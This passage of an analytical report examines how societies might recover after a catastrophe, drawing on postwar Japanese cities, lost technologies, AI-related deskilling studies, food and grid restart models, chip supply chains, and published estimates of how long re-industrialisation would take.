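Cities can also recover from enormous physical damage. American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities in 1944 and 1945, and some cities lost half their population to death or flight. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* compared the cities' sizes before and after the bombing and found that even shocks this large had little long-run effect on them. Most bombed cities returned to their prewar growth trend, relative to the rest of the country, within about 15 years. Nagasaki did so by around 1960 and Hiroshima by around 1975.

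In later work on 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city regained its population, its share of Japan's manufacturing and the particular industries it had before. Within Hiroshima, the pattern of homes and businesses also returned. The bomb had flattened the centre and spared the outskirts, yet within five years the centre was again the busiest part of the city.

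Recovery was less complete at the neighbourhood level. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, an article about the firebombing of Tokyo, reports slightly worse social and economic outcomes decades later in the areas that suffered most. The differences varied from year to year but lasted through a period of extraordinary growth.

Studies of this kind compare cities with one another, so they provide only limited evidence about recovery. If every Japanese city had lost half its industry and never regained it, each would have kept its old share and the method would have shown no change. Income per head is better evidence for the whole country, and it returned to its prewar level by the mid-1950s. By then Japan had received American aid and could import oil, ore and machinery. Most of its engineers and factory workers had survived, as had its civil service. Japan therefore resembled profile A, except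 that outsiders with working industries helped it rebuild.

### Are technologies ever lost for good?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2011 that no kind of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. People still make oxcarts, spin thread by hand and keep old machines running as a hobby. More recently, Étienne Fortier-Dubois reviewed the famous examples of lost technology and found that most were never really lost, had never worked, or had no remaining use.

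*Technically Lost* is partly a reply to them, but it agrees with much of what they say. It identifies only one lost technology that people have not since rediscovered, matched or replaced, an early electronic music machine called the Electronium. The essay lists more technologies that disappeared only for a time, sometimes for centuries. For example, printers in the medieval Middle East used tin plates to print blocks of text from the ninth century to the fourteenth, and the craft then vanished so thoroughly that historians only recently learned it had existed.

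As that example suggests, the known number of permanent losses is a minimum, because nobody can list a technology that left no trace. This bias probably matters little for major modern industries, which leave many traces.

More important for survivors is how long a loss lasts and what it takes to reverse it.

| What people lost | What they still had | How it came back |
|---|---|---|
| The cure for scurvy, in the Royal Navy | Medical records and a supply of fruit | Scientists rediscovered it in the early 1900s, about half a century later |
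| Fogbank | A pilot plant and a few records | A new factory, national laboratories and commercial suppliers, within eight years |
| Polaroid instant film | Machines and some former staff | New chemistry from outside suppliers, in about two years |

People who know that a recipe works, but not why, cannot tell which changes to it are safe. This was the problem with Fogbank, and also with the Royal Navy's lemon juice. The Navy had issued the juice to its sailors since the 1790s without knowing why it prevented scurvy, so in 1860 it switched to a substitute that didn't work.

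When Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, a small group bought machines from its last factory and hired some of the people who had run them. The group still had to redesign the film because some ingredients were no longer available, but it could order new chemicals from specialist firms. Its early versions worked, but they were worse than the original.

These cases are consistent with Kelly's claim if it means that technologies seldom vanish permanently, but that is much less reassuring for people who have just lost one. Each modern recovery relied on an economy with specialist suppliers, laboratories and enough spare money to pay for failed attempts. Poorer societies have also regained skills, as Greece did with writing and England with the potter's wheel, but they took centuries and seem to have learned from neighbours. Hobbyists who practise crafts such as spinning thread by hand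 would be a great help after a catastrophe, but none of them make transformers for a national grid.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

In all these cases the skill faded after production stopped or people left, but AI could weaken skills while everyone stays at work and output rises. The most discussed evidence comes from Poland, where *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

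In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked suspicious areas on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. Afterwards the doctors used it for some examinations and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The nineteen doctors who took part had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

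| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. If AI caused the drop, it made doctors noticeably worse at an important task within months.

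Critics have good reasons to doubt that it did. The study was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors miss more. Also, as the last row of the table shows, even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. That gap is small enough to be chance, but one would also expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

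The doctors might have done worse without AI because they had got used to a box appearing around each suspicious area and were searching the screen less actively, a habit they could perhaps drop within days. They might instead have become less able to recognise an adenoma, which would be far more serious. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by taking AI away for a month and checking whether detection recovered. This is the most important experiment for profile D, where people lose their AI systems after coming to rely on them.

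Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator after years of flying with automation. Their hand-flying was still mostly good, but they did worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what had gone wrong when an instrument failed, the skills a crew would need most if the automation stopped.

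### Programmers and students who learn with AI

Unlike experienced doctors, who already have skills to lose, beginners who rely on AI may never acquire them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), tested this with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. All had to complete tasks using an unfamiliar code library, and half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

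The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so on average they learned less for little or no gain in speed. Those who had the assistant write the code learned least, while those who asked it to explain ideas did about as well as programmers working without it.

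Anthropic carried out the study, and the result is somewhat more believable because it doesn't help the company sell its AI coding tools. But the study covers only one short session and an immediate quiz. A programmer who used the library every day for a year might catch up, or might hand over more of the work to AI and fall further behind.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in a larger experiment, with nearly a thousand school pupils practising mathematics in Turkey. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, in a version teachers had helped to design, did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. Relying on AI need not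 damage learning, but people under pressure to finish a job have little reason to choose a tool that gives them hints instead of answers.

Italy accidentally tested the effect of taking AI away from working programmers when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers there with others in Europe and first reported that Italian output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Many Italians had found ways around the block, so the recovery is weak evidence of how well they could work unaided. With a larger sample, Kreitmeir and Raschky later found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. AI tools did far less of a programmer's job in 2023 than in 2026, so a repeat of the ban would probably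 do much more harm.

### How far reliance has gone

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Elsewhere, many people use it at work but few use it every day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Fewer people are training to do computing work themselves. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by more than 12% in a year.

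These figures measure use, which is a poor guide to lost skill. Under Gallup's question, someone who asks AI to tidy up an email every morning counts as a heavier user than a hospital technician who consults it twice a year, when a scanner fails in a way nobody on the staff understands. Yet the technician might be much more dependent on AI than the email writer, who could easily manage without it.

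The share of code that AI writes has a similar problem. It does not measure how many people could find and repair a fault in the code without AI, which is what matters. Programmers stopped writing most machine instructions by hand decades ago, when compilers began to translate their programs automatically, yet people could still maintain software. The laboratories are also unusual workplaces because most of their engineers learned to program before AI could do it for them.

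Falling enrolment affects who will be programming in the 2030s, so it isn't evidence about the skill of today's programmers. The fall may be temporary. The number of new computing students at American research universities fell by about half after the dot-com crash of 2000, then more than recovered when the jobs came back. This time the jobs might come back in a different form. Junior programmers have traditionally learned by fixing small faults and writing simple features, the work that firms now find easiest to give to AI. A firm that stops hiring beginners can go years without noticing any harm, because its senior staff still know how the systems work, but it will have nobody to replace them when they retire.

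## Engineering studies of restarting food, energy and manufacturing

The people who revived Polaroid film and relearned how to make Fogbank had electricity and could buy chemicals and tools, which survivors of infrastructure loss could not do. Survivors would need food first, then power, then fuel and metal, and eventually factories. Researchers have modelled the food supply in some detail, and engineers have restarted real power grids, but the evidence on rebuilding industry is mostly expert judgment.

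### Food before the next harvest

Food would stop reaching shops long before any harvest failed, because lorries, cold stores and payment systems all need electricity or fuel. Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, modelled this for the United States. They linked the grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack damaged the grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. If repairs took a year, the model predicts a famine.

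The year-long case assumes that a nuclear weapon explodes high above the country and damages electronics across most of it with an electromagnetic pulse. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse and Geomagnetic Disturbance* considers damage on that scale unlikely from an attacker with only basic nuclear weapons, though an advanced nuclear power might cause it.

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, roughly estimates that the world's stored food would last about four months. It counts about three months of grain and one month of food in homes, shops and warehouses, and assumes that people eat an almost vegan diet and waste little. How long the food lasted would depend heavily on the season, because farmers in the northern hemisphere grow most of the world's grain, and their stores are full in October and nearly empty in early summer.

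### Harvests without fertiliser or fuel

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much wheat, maize, rice and soybeans farmers could grow after a global failure of electricity. These crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. The paper's statistical model relates yields in small areas all over the world to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. The researchers then reduced those inputs in the model to what farmers would have left.

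In the first year, farmers still have fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* puts the diesel in storage at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent and a normal year's use on farms at 111 million. Fertiliser factories stop at once, and leftover stocks cover about an eighth of normal nitrogen use. Irrigation pumps that run on electricity or diesel also stop. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and their only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle.

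Under these assumptions, wheat yields fall by 37% in the first year and 48% after that. Maize falls by 30% and then 48%, soybeans by 15% and then 42%, and rice by 32% and then 35%. In some heavily industrialised farming areas, such as parts of central Europe, the loss reaches 75%.

The crops depend on different inputs. In the model, going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to none cuts wheat yields by 45%. Maize suffers most from losing irrigation, which cuts its yields by 40%. Soybeans get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria, so fertiliser hardly affects them, but losing machinery cuts their yields by 36%. Pesticides make a large difference only to wheat, whose yields fall by 39% without them.

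The fuel estimate is optimistic, because farms would need three-quarters of the stored diesel, and lorries, trains and emergency generators would have to share the rest. The yield estimates are probably optimistic too. The model's figures for farming without tractors come from places where farmers have never had them, and those farmers own oxen, know how to use them and plant seed that suits poor soil. A farmer in Iowa who lost a tractor would have none of these advantages. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on seeds or farmers' skills, and they expect most of the factors they left out to make the losses worse. The model also shows rice yields rising by more than 10% without pesticides, which illustrates that it measures correlations rather than causal effects.

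Cole and colleagues used a simpler method, estimating the loss from yields from before farming was industrialized. American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below the world average in 2000, and Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40% below it, so they assumed yields would fall by 60%. They still concluded that farmers could meet 115% of human food needs if people stopped feeding edible crops to animals, stopped making biofuel and halved the 35% of food lost after harvest.

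That surplus is hard to reproduce from the paper's own inputs. Forty per cent of 3.8 billion tonnes of food (dry weight) is about 1.5 billion tonnes. Losing 17.5% of that would leave about 1.25 billion, which is less than the paper's figure of about 1.5 billion for human consumption. If 45% of the original 3.8 billion tonnes were lost instead of 60%, which is closer to the later model, about 1.7 billion would remain after the same 17.5% loss. Whether the world could feed everyone therefore depends on which estimate is right, and nobody can test that in advance.

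| Continent | Yield loss in the first year, then later (Moersdorf and colleagues) | Stored food, in months (Cole and colleagues) | Food per person without industry, in kcal a day (Cole and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% throughout | 1.7 | 1,800 |
| Asia | About 32% throughout | 3.4 | 2,200 |
| Europe | 25%, then 44% | 6.9 | 1,300 |
| South America | 25%, then 44% | 5.0 | 3,300 |
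| North America | 30%, then 48% | 9.7 | 5,500 |
| Oceania | 30%, then 48% | 13.2 | 7,400 |

Africa would lose the smallest share of its harvest but has the smallest food stores, so it could go hungry first. North America would lose nearly half its harvest and still grow more than twice what its people need. The two studies' estimates differ most for Europe. Cole and colleagues assume, based on wheat, that European farms now produce seven times as much as they did before industrialization. This implies a loss of 86%, compared with 44% in the other study.

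Cole and colleagues suggest matching people with food by moving 280 million people from Europe and 160 million from Africa, mostly to North America. Wind-powered ships would carry the people there and bring grain back. The researchers deliberately leave out politics and economics. No such fleet exists, and the receiving countries would have to agree to take in 440 million people during the worst crisis in their history.

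These studies are also less independent than they look. All three share a co-author, David Denkenberger, who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a charity that researches food supply after catastrophes. He also co-wrote *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), which concludes that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter, basic health care and transport in the short and medium term.

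### Who would work the land

Without tractors, farmers would need draft animals. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle and 1.7 billion hectares of cultivated land, or 1.2 hectares for each animal. Before industrialisation, one draft animal typically worked 7.4 hectares, so Cole and colleagues expect a large surplus of animals. But most of these cattle have never pulled a plough, most mechanised farms have no plough for an animal to pull, and hungry people might eat the cattle before anyone trained them.

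Farming would also need far more people. In *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding after a catastrophe, Lewis Dartnell describes methods from Britain's agricultural revolution that need little industry. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse under Dartnell's supervision, reports that one worker using these methods well could support five other people. About one person in six would have to farm, compared with a few in every hundred in rich countries today. In a separate essay, Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming and already have many of the skills.

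Everyone else would have to learn during what Dartnell calls the grace period, when survivors can still live on leftover goods. Rodriguez expects this to last one to ten years if half the world's people have already died and many more die in the struggle over supplies. In profile A, where infrastructure fails but most people live, survivors would finish the same stores within months, so they would have much less time to learn.

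### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start. A coal-fired station has to grind coal, pump water into its boiler and run its fans before it generates anything. After a total blackout, engineers begin with "black-start" generators, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines that can start from batteries or a small diesel engine. A hydroelectric plant is especially suitable because it needs only enough power to open its gates and energise its generator.

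The engineers send this power along a single line to a larger station and reconnect customers a few at a time, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. If too many fridges and heaters come on together, the generator slows down and disconnects itself, and the engineers have to start again. Each live patch of the grid is called an island, and engineers can join two islands once they are running in step.

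Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids on 28 April 2025, after both countries lost all power at 12:33. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) that Spain first drew power from France and Morocco and then used its own black-start plants, which can start without outside power. Portugal began with two black-start plants and later got help from Spain. By 15:30 Spain had eight separate sections of its grid running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Portugal restored its transmission grid by 00:22 the next day and Spain by 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it was meeting 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

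Even in this fast recovery, some black-start units failed to start, and some grid companies and large customers had trouble communicating, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. Digital Substation reports that the investigators recommend black-start tests at least every three years.

The Iberian restart is good evidence because it really happened, but conditions were favourable. The equipment was mostly undamaged, the staff were at work and the neighbouring countries had power. In a worldwide failure Spain could not draw power from France, so Portugal's two plants are the better precedent. Engineers would also have to work quickly, because the batteries that run substation switches and keep phone masts working typically last only hours. Gas-fired power stations would need pipelines, some of which use electric pumps. Regions with large dams would probably get power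 back first.

Venezuela is a more worrying precedent. Chatham House's *Reforming Venezuela's electricity sector* (2021) describes blackouts that worsened steadily from 2010 and culminated in a week-long outage. The authorities then rationed power in 20 states, which Chatham House attributes to grid damage, fuel shortages and a lack of the technical skill to repair and manage the grid. Blackouts were still common years later, even though the rest of the world had working factories and plenty of engineers.

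### Large transformers

How long a blackout lasts depends largely on whether equipment breaks. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening switches remotely, and crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. An attack that destroyed equipment would be far worse, particularly if it destroyed the large transformers that raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines and lower it again for customers. These transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order, so one grid's spare may not fit another.

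The usual wait for a large transformer rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to around 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. Power Magazine reports that it had reached 128 weeks by the second quarter of 2025, or 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Some buyers waited up to four years, and pv magazine USA (2026) reported waits of the same length in May 2026. Behr (2025), in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, reports that imports would make up 80% of the US supply of large transformers that year.

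Much of the wait for a large transformer is time spent in a queue, which has grown partly because data centres need transformers too. Moersdorf and colleagues cite 12 to 24 months for production alone. After a disaster, governments could put hospitals and waterworks ahead of data centres, so a single region might get replacements sooner than current waits suggest. If the failure were worldwide, however, transformer factories would have no electricity, and they would also need special steel, copper, insulation and skilled workers. People would probably have to take the first large transformers from parts of the grid they had decided to do without.

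People could generate small amounts of power locally. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators from car alternators. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of generating electricity from cars that run on gas from heated wood. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted a generator. That would light a village and run some pumps and radios, but it is little more than half the energy, in all forms, that the United States uses per person each year.

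### Is the easy coal and oil gone?

The astronomer Fred Hoyle warned in 1964 that a civilization gets only one chance at high technology, because it uses up the coal, oil and rich ores that a successor would need. He had a good point about oil. Edwin Drake's 1859 well in Pennsylvania struck oil at 21 metres, while many wells today go down several kilometres. BP estimated that the world had about 1.7 trillion barrels of proved reserves in 2020, but "proved" means that companies can extract the oil profitably with modern equipment, which survivors might not have.

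Coal is more encouraging. By BP's count, proved reserves were about 1.07 trillion tonnes, more than a century's supply at the current rate of use, and some of this coal lies close to the surface. Rodriguez points out that one surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. This shows how much shallow coal remains, but the miners used giant machines to remove the rock above it. Survivors with hand tools could start on coal that was already uncovered, if the pit had not flooded, but they would need railways to carry it from thinly populated Wyoming to wherever people lived. Rodriguez judges that the remaining resources would support one recovery, or a few, but perhaps not many, which is one reason some people propose leaving shallow coal in the ground.

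Hydropower needs no fuel and supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity, which is more than the world generated from all sources in 1960. Dams can last for a century, although their generators need new bearings and insulation much sooner. Many dams are far from cities and depend on long transmission lines and large transformers.

Charcoal can replace coal for smelting iron, and Brazilian firms still make millions of tonnes of iron a year with it. A rough calculation suggests that there is enough land for charcoal to support iron production on a nineteenth-century scale, but not on today's. Suppose a tonne of iron takes 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, which takes about three tonnes of dry wood, and a hectare of managed woodland grows three tonnes of wood a year. Making a tonne of iron a year would then take about one hectare. British furnaces made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850,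 so they would have needed about a tenth of Great Britain's land. The world now makes about 1.4 billion tonnes of iron from ore each year, which would take about a third of the world's forests.

### Metal that people have already smelted

Survivors would need to smelt much less iron than the Victorians did, because so much refined metal is already above ground. In 2010 a United Nations review estimated that richer countries had 7 to 14 tonnes of iron per person in use in buildings, vehicles and machines, along with 140 to 300 kilograms of copper. The world average for iron was about 2.2 tonnes. The iron now in use for about 300 people in a rich country is as much as all the smelters of Roman Britain made in a year at their peak.

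If many people died, each survivor would have even more scrap metal, though much of it is inside reinforced concrete and would take work to extract. A smith can reshape steel at around 1,000°C, but melting it takes about 1,500°C. Copper from wiring also makes recycled steel crack when people work it hot. Salvage could delay the return of smelting, as it seems to have done in post-Roman Britain. This delay would do little harm while the scrap lasted, provided somebody kept practising smelting ore.

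### Which processes unlock the others

Dartnell looked for simple processes that make many others possible. Rodriguez's summary is useful, but Rodriguez calls it a rough draft and warns that parts are probably wrong. For example, it mixes up the steps in its account of lime.

Lime is a good material to make first because it needs only a hot kiln and limestone, chalk or seashells. At about 900°C, the stone or shell gives off carbon dioxide and becomes quicklime. Adding water turns quicklime into slaked lime, which people can use to make mortar, treat sewage and improve acid soil.

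Slaked lime also turns mild alkalis into stronger ones. Wood ash contains the mild alkali potash, and the ash of some seaweeds contains another, soda. Mixing soda with slaked lime produces caustic soda, which turns fat into hard soap and helps separate the fibres in wood to make paper. Soda is also used in glass, because it lets sand melt at a temperature a simple furnace can reach.

Acids are harder to make. Manufacturers use sulphuric acid to make fertiliser, batteries, explosives and many other chemicals. People have already mined most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, but survivors could roast pyrite, or fool's gold, which gives off sulphur dioxide. Turning this gas into acid takes further chemistry and containers that resist the acid, such as the lead-lined rooms that British manufacturers used in the eighteenth century.

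Wood can supply other chemicals. Heating it in a sealed metal container and cooling the vapours produces acetic acid, acetone, methanol and tar. This leaves charcoal, which can fuel a furnace for metal.

Machine tools are important because they can make parts for more machine tools. In the 1980s David Gingery, an American machinist, built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. He cast scrap aluminium, which melts at only 660°C, into parts for a lathe, then used the lathe to help make the other machines. Other hobbyists have done the same by following his books, so the instructions evidently work. But Gingery already knew how to machine metal, and he and his readers could buy bolts, drill bits and electric motors.

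Each of these processes has been used before, often for centuries, so we know they can work. Dartnell's order, and the claim that survivors could work through it without great difficulty, are expert judgment. Nobody has tried the whole sequence with only salvaged materials and books. A trial would be cheap compared with most research on catastrophes and would quickly show which instructions leave out something important.

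Rodriguez also writes in the draft that cables and transformers are not particularly difficult to make once people have mastered metalworking. That is fair for the small transformers of the 1880s, which were coils of wire around an iron core, but not true of the large ones that utilities now wait years for.

### Why advanced chips are different

A single region could carry out most nineteenth-century industrial processes with local coal, ore and workers, but no region makes advanced computer chips by itself. Manufacturers melt the silicon, which must be almost perfectly pure, in crucibles made with quartz that comes mainly from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals and many of the polished wafers. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and the software used to design them comes mainly from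 American companies and itself runs on advanced chips.

Chip factories print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. So far only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has sold machines that do this. In each machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, and extremely smooth mirrors direct it onto the wafer. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and lasers, and ASML has thousands of other suppliers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, but had not yet made a working chip with it. China needed years even though it had money, electricity, a huge electronics industry and people with the relevant tacit knowledge.

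Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand processing steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, only about one chip in 23,000 would work. At 99.9%, more than a third would work. Workers reach such accuracy by making enormous numbers of chips and correcting small faults, so a factory that made a few hundred a year would have little chance to learn.

Some specialist suppliers can be replaced. Before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine made about half of the purified neon that chipmakers used. Chipmakers coped by using stocks, recycling the gas and finding other suppliers, which was possible because only one supply had failed. After a catastrophe many would fail together, and the damage could spread well beyond the factories it destroyed. Juan Garcia and colleagues summarise a model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia destroys 3% of the world's industry, and broken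 supply chains then reduce global industrial output by as much as 25%. Disruption of that kind would be especially damaging to chipmaking, which has so many sole suppliers.

Simpler chips would be much easier to make. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, compared with hundreds of billions in the largest AI processors today. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip in a garage with about 100 transistors and features as small as those on Intel's 1971 chip. He bought the wafers ready-made and used second-hand laboratory equipment, so he still relied on the existing supply chain, but he showed that one skilled person can carry out the basic process.

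A society could regain steel, railways, radio and electric light long before it could make a modern processor. It could keep using computers in the meantime, because billions of existing chips would survive almost any disaster. Many could work for decades if people replaced the batteries, fans and power supplies around them. But modern power stations, tractors and telephone networks also contain chips, so engineers would have to decide which machines to keep running with spare chips and which to rebuild with older controls.

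## Estimates of the odds and time of recovery after an AI catastrophe

Engineers can list what survivors would have to rebuild, but they can't say how long it would take or how likely it would be to succeed. A few researchers have tried to estimate both. Most assume that nearly everyone has died and that the survivors live by hunting and gathering. A partial AI catastrophe could be much less severe, so these estimates are poor forecasts of recovery from one, but they help show which assumptions matter most.

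### From hunting and gathering back to industry

Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate in her 2019–2020 draft. She supposes that a catastrophe kills 90% to 99.9% of people and that the survivors' descendants lose both industry and farming. She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because after the last ice age, people in several separate regions took it up within about 5,000 years of one another. Industry is harder to recover, and because people farmed for roughly 10,000 years before Britain industrialized, she takes that as the average wait.

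The actual wait could be much shorter or longer. Rodriguez assumes that every year brings the same small chance of an industrial revolution, however long people have already waited. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of industrializing within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

If the average wait is 10,000 years, 90% of waits fall between about 500 and 30,000 years. Rodriguez says that with this average, half of all "re-run histories" would industrialize as early as ours did, but the formula gives 63%. The average would have to be about 14,400 years for the share to be half. In her pessimistic version, only one history in ten would have industrialized so early, which raises the average to about 90,000 years.

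Survivors would have more to work with than the first farmers did, so Rodriguez estimates how much each advantage or handicap would change the pace of recovery.

| What differs the second time | Pace compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
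| Possible dislike of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives 2.7 and multiplying all the high ones gives 90, so recovery would go roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. It would take 100 to 3,700 years if the average wait is 10,000 years, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if it is 90,000.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls a very speculative factor. Without it, the estimated speed-up would range from about 0.5 to 9 times, so survivors might industrialize more slowly than their ancestors did. She argues that Europe would have got through the Middle Ages much faster with the scientific method, and that many present-day norms are centuries old. China's dynasties support that view, though the Roman tax system is a counterexample.

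### The chance of lasting long enough

Rodriguez then asks whether people would survive until industry returned. She considers only natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and enormous volcanic eruptions. Because the genus *Homo* has lasted so long, she puts the yearly chance of natural extinction at no more than about one in 870,000. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

*e*^(−*t*/870,000)

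This gives 99.99% for 100 years, 99.6% for 3,700 years and about 96% for 33,000 years. Rodriguez's range is 97% to 99.99%. Her 97% matches a slightly different calculation, in which the wait for industry is random and averages 30,000 years. The chance that industry arrives before extinction is then 870,000 / (870,000 + 30,000), or about 97%.

The choice of formula makes little difference here but a large one at the highest extinction rate she considers, one in 14,000 a year, which is based only on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*. At that rate, the chance of recovery is 32% if the wait is random and averages 30,000 years, but only 9% if survivors need exactly 33,000 years, because a random wait often ends early. Both extinction rates are upper limits, so the true natural extinction risk may be much smaller.

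More seriously, the calculation allows only one way to fail, which is natural extinction. Under Rodriguez's assumptions, people who avoid it are certain to industrialize eventually, so her 97% leaves out permanent stagnation, as well as wars, engineered diseases and any other disaster people might cause along the way. A 10% chance that something blocked industry for good would lower the 96% to about 87%.

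Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did before, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Her draft also describes a food trap, in which farmers who barely feed themselves won't risk a harvest on a new method, so they never grow enough food to support inventors.

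Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a particular date, even after a long delay, does not prove that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what keeps every route to recovery closed. A warmer climate might prevent farming in some regions, but it would have to prevent it everywhere to rule out recovery by that route.

### Why one industrial revolution settles so little

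A single event is consistent with very different average waits. Suppose that industrialization has a constant yearly chance of occurring and first came 10,000 years after farming. It would have had only a 5% chance of coming that late if the average wait were 3,300 years, and only a 5% chance of coming that early if the average were 195,000 years. Any average in that range, which spans a factor of nearly 60, fits reasonably well.

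Historians can't narrow this range by counting other industrial revolutions, because British methods spread around the world before anyone else could industrialize independently. The Americas came closest to being a separate trial. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, notes in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future* that people there had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industrial technology. European conquest then ended their independent development, so nobody knows whether they would have industrialized.

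Near misses at industrialization are hard to interpret too. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) used blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery, and its farm output grew faster than its population. Some historians think a large market of people with money to spend is enough to start an industrial revolution. If so, China's growth stalled because of bad luck. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them. Rodriguez adopts the second view to be cautious, but nobody knows how rare that combination is.

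The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful. Britain in 1700 had printing, clocks and cast iron, which no farmer had in 5000 BC, so the chance of an industrial revolution had presumably risen over time. Survivors would start with a higher chance than the first farmers, partly because they would know that engines and aircraft can work. A reader who commented on Rodriguez's draft guessed that recovery would take only about 200 years, with about 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and another 100 to industrialize. The commenter reasoned that invention was the slow part of history, and survivors would have old machines and diagrams to copy.

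Two hundred years is probably too optimistic an estimate for people who had lost even farming, since Vitruvius's book did little to help later builders make concrete. But Rodriguez assumes that surviving knowledge would at most double the speed of recovery, which looks too low for people who could read about germs and electricity.

The estimate also needs a clearer endpoint. Rodriguez writes of returning to current technology, but the 10,000 years she counts end with Britain's industrial revolution, more than two centuries ago. Adding 200 years would hardly change a recovery time of 33,000 years, but it would triple one of 100 years.

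### Jehn, MacAskill and Belfield

Florian Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern developed country would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to build a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialize. He bases the first figure partly on how long farming took to become established in the Near East, takes the second from Wand and Hoyer, and bases the third on the falling share of European workers in agriculture since about 1500.

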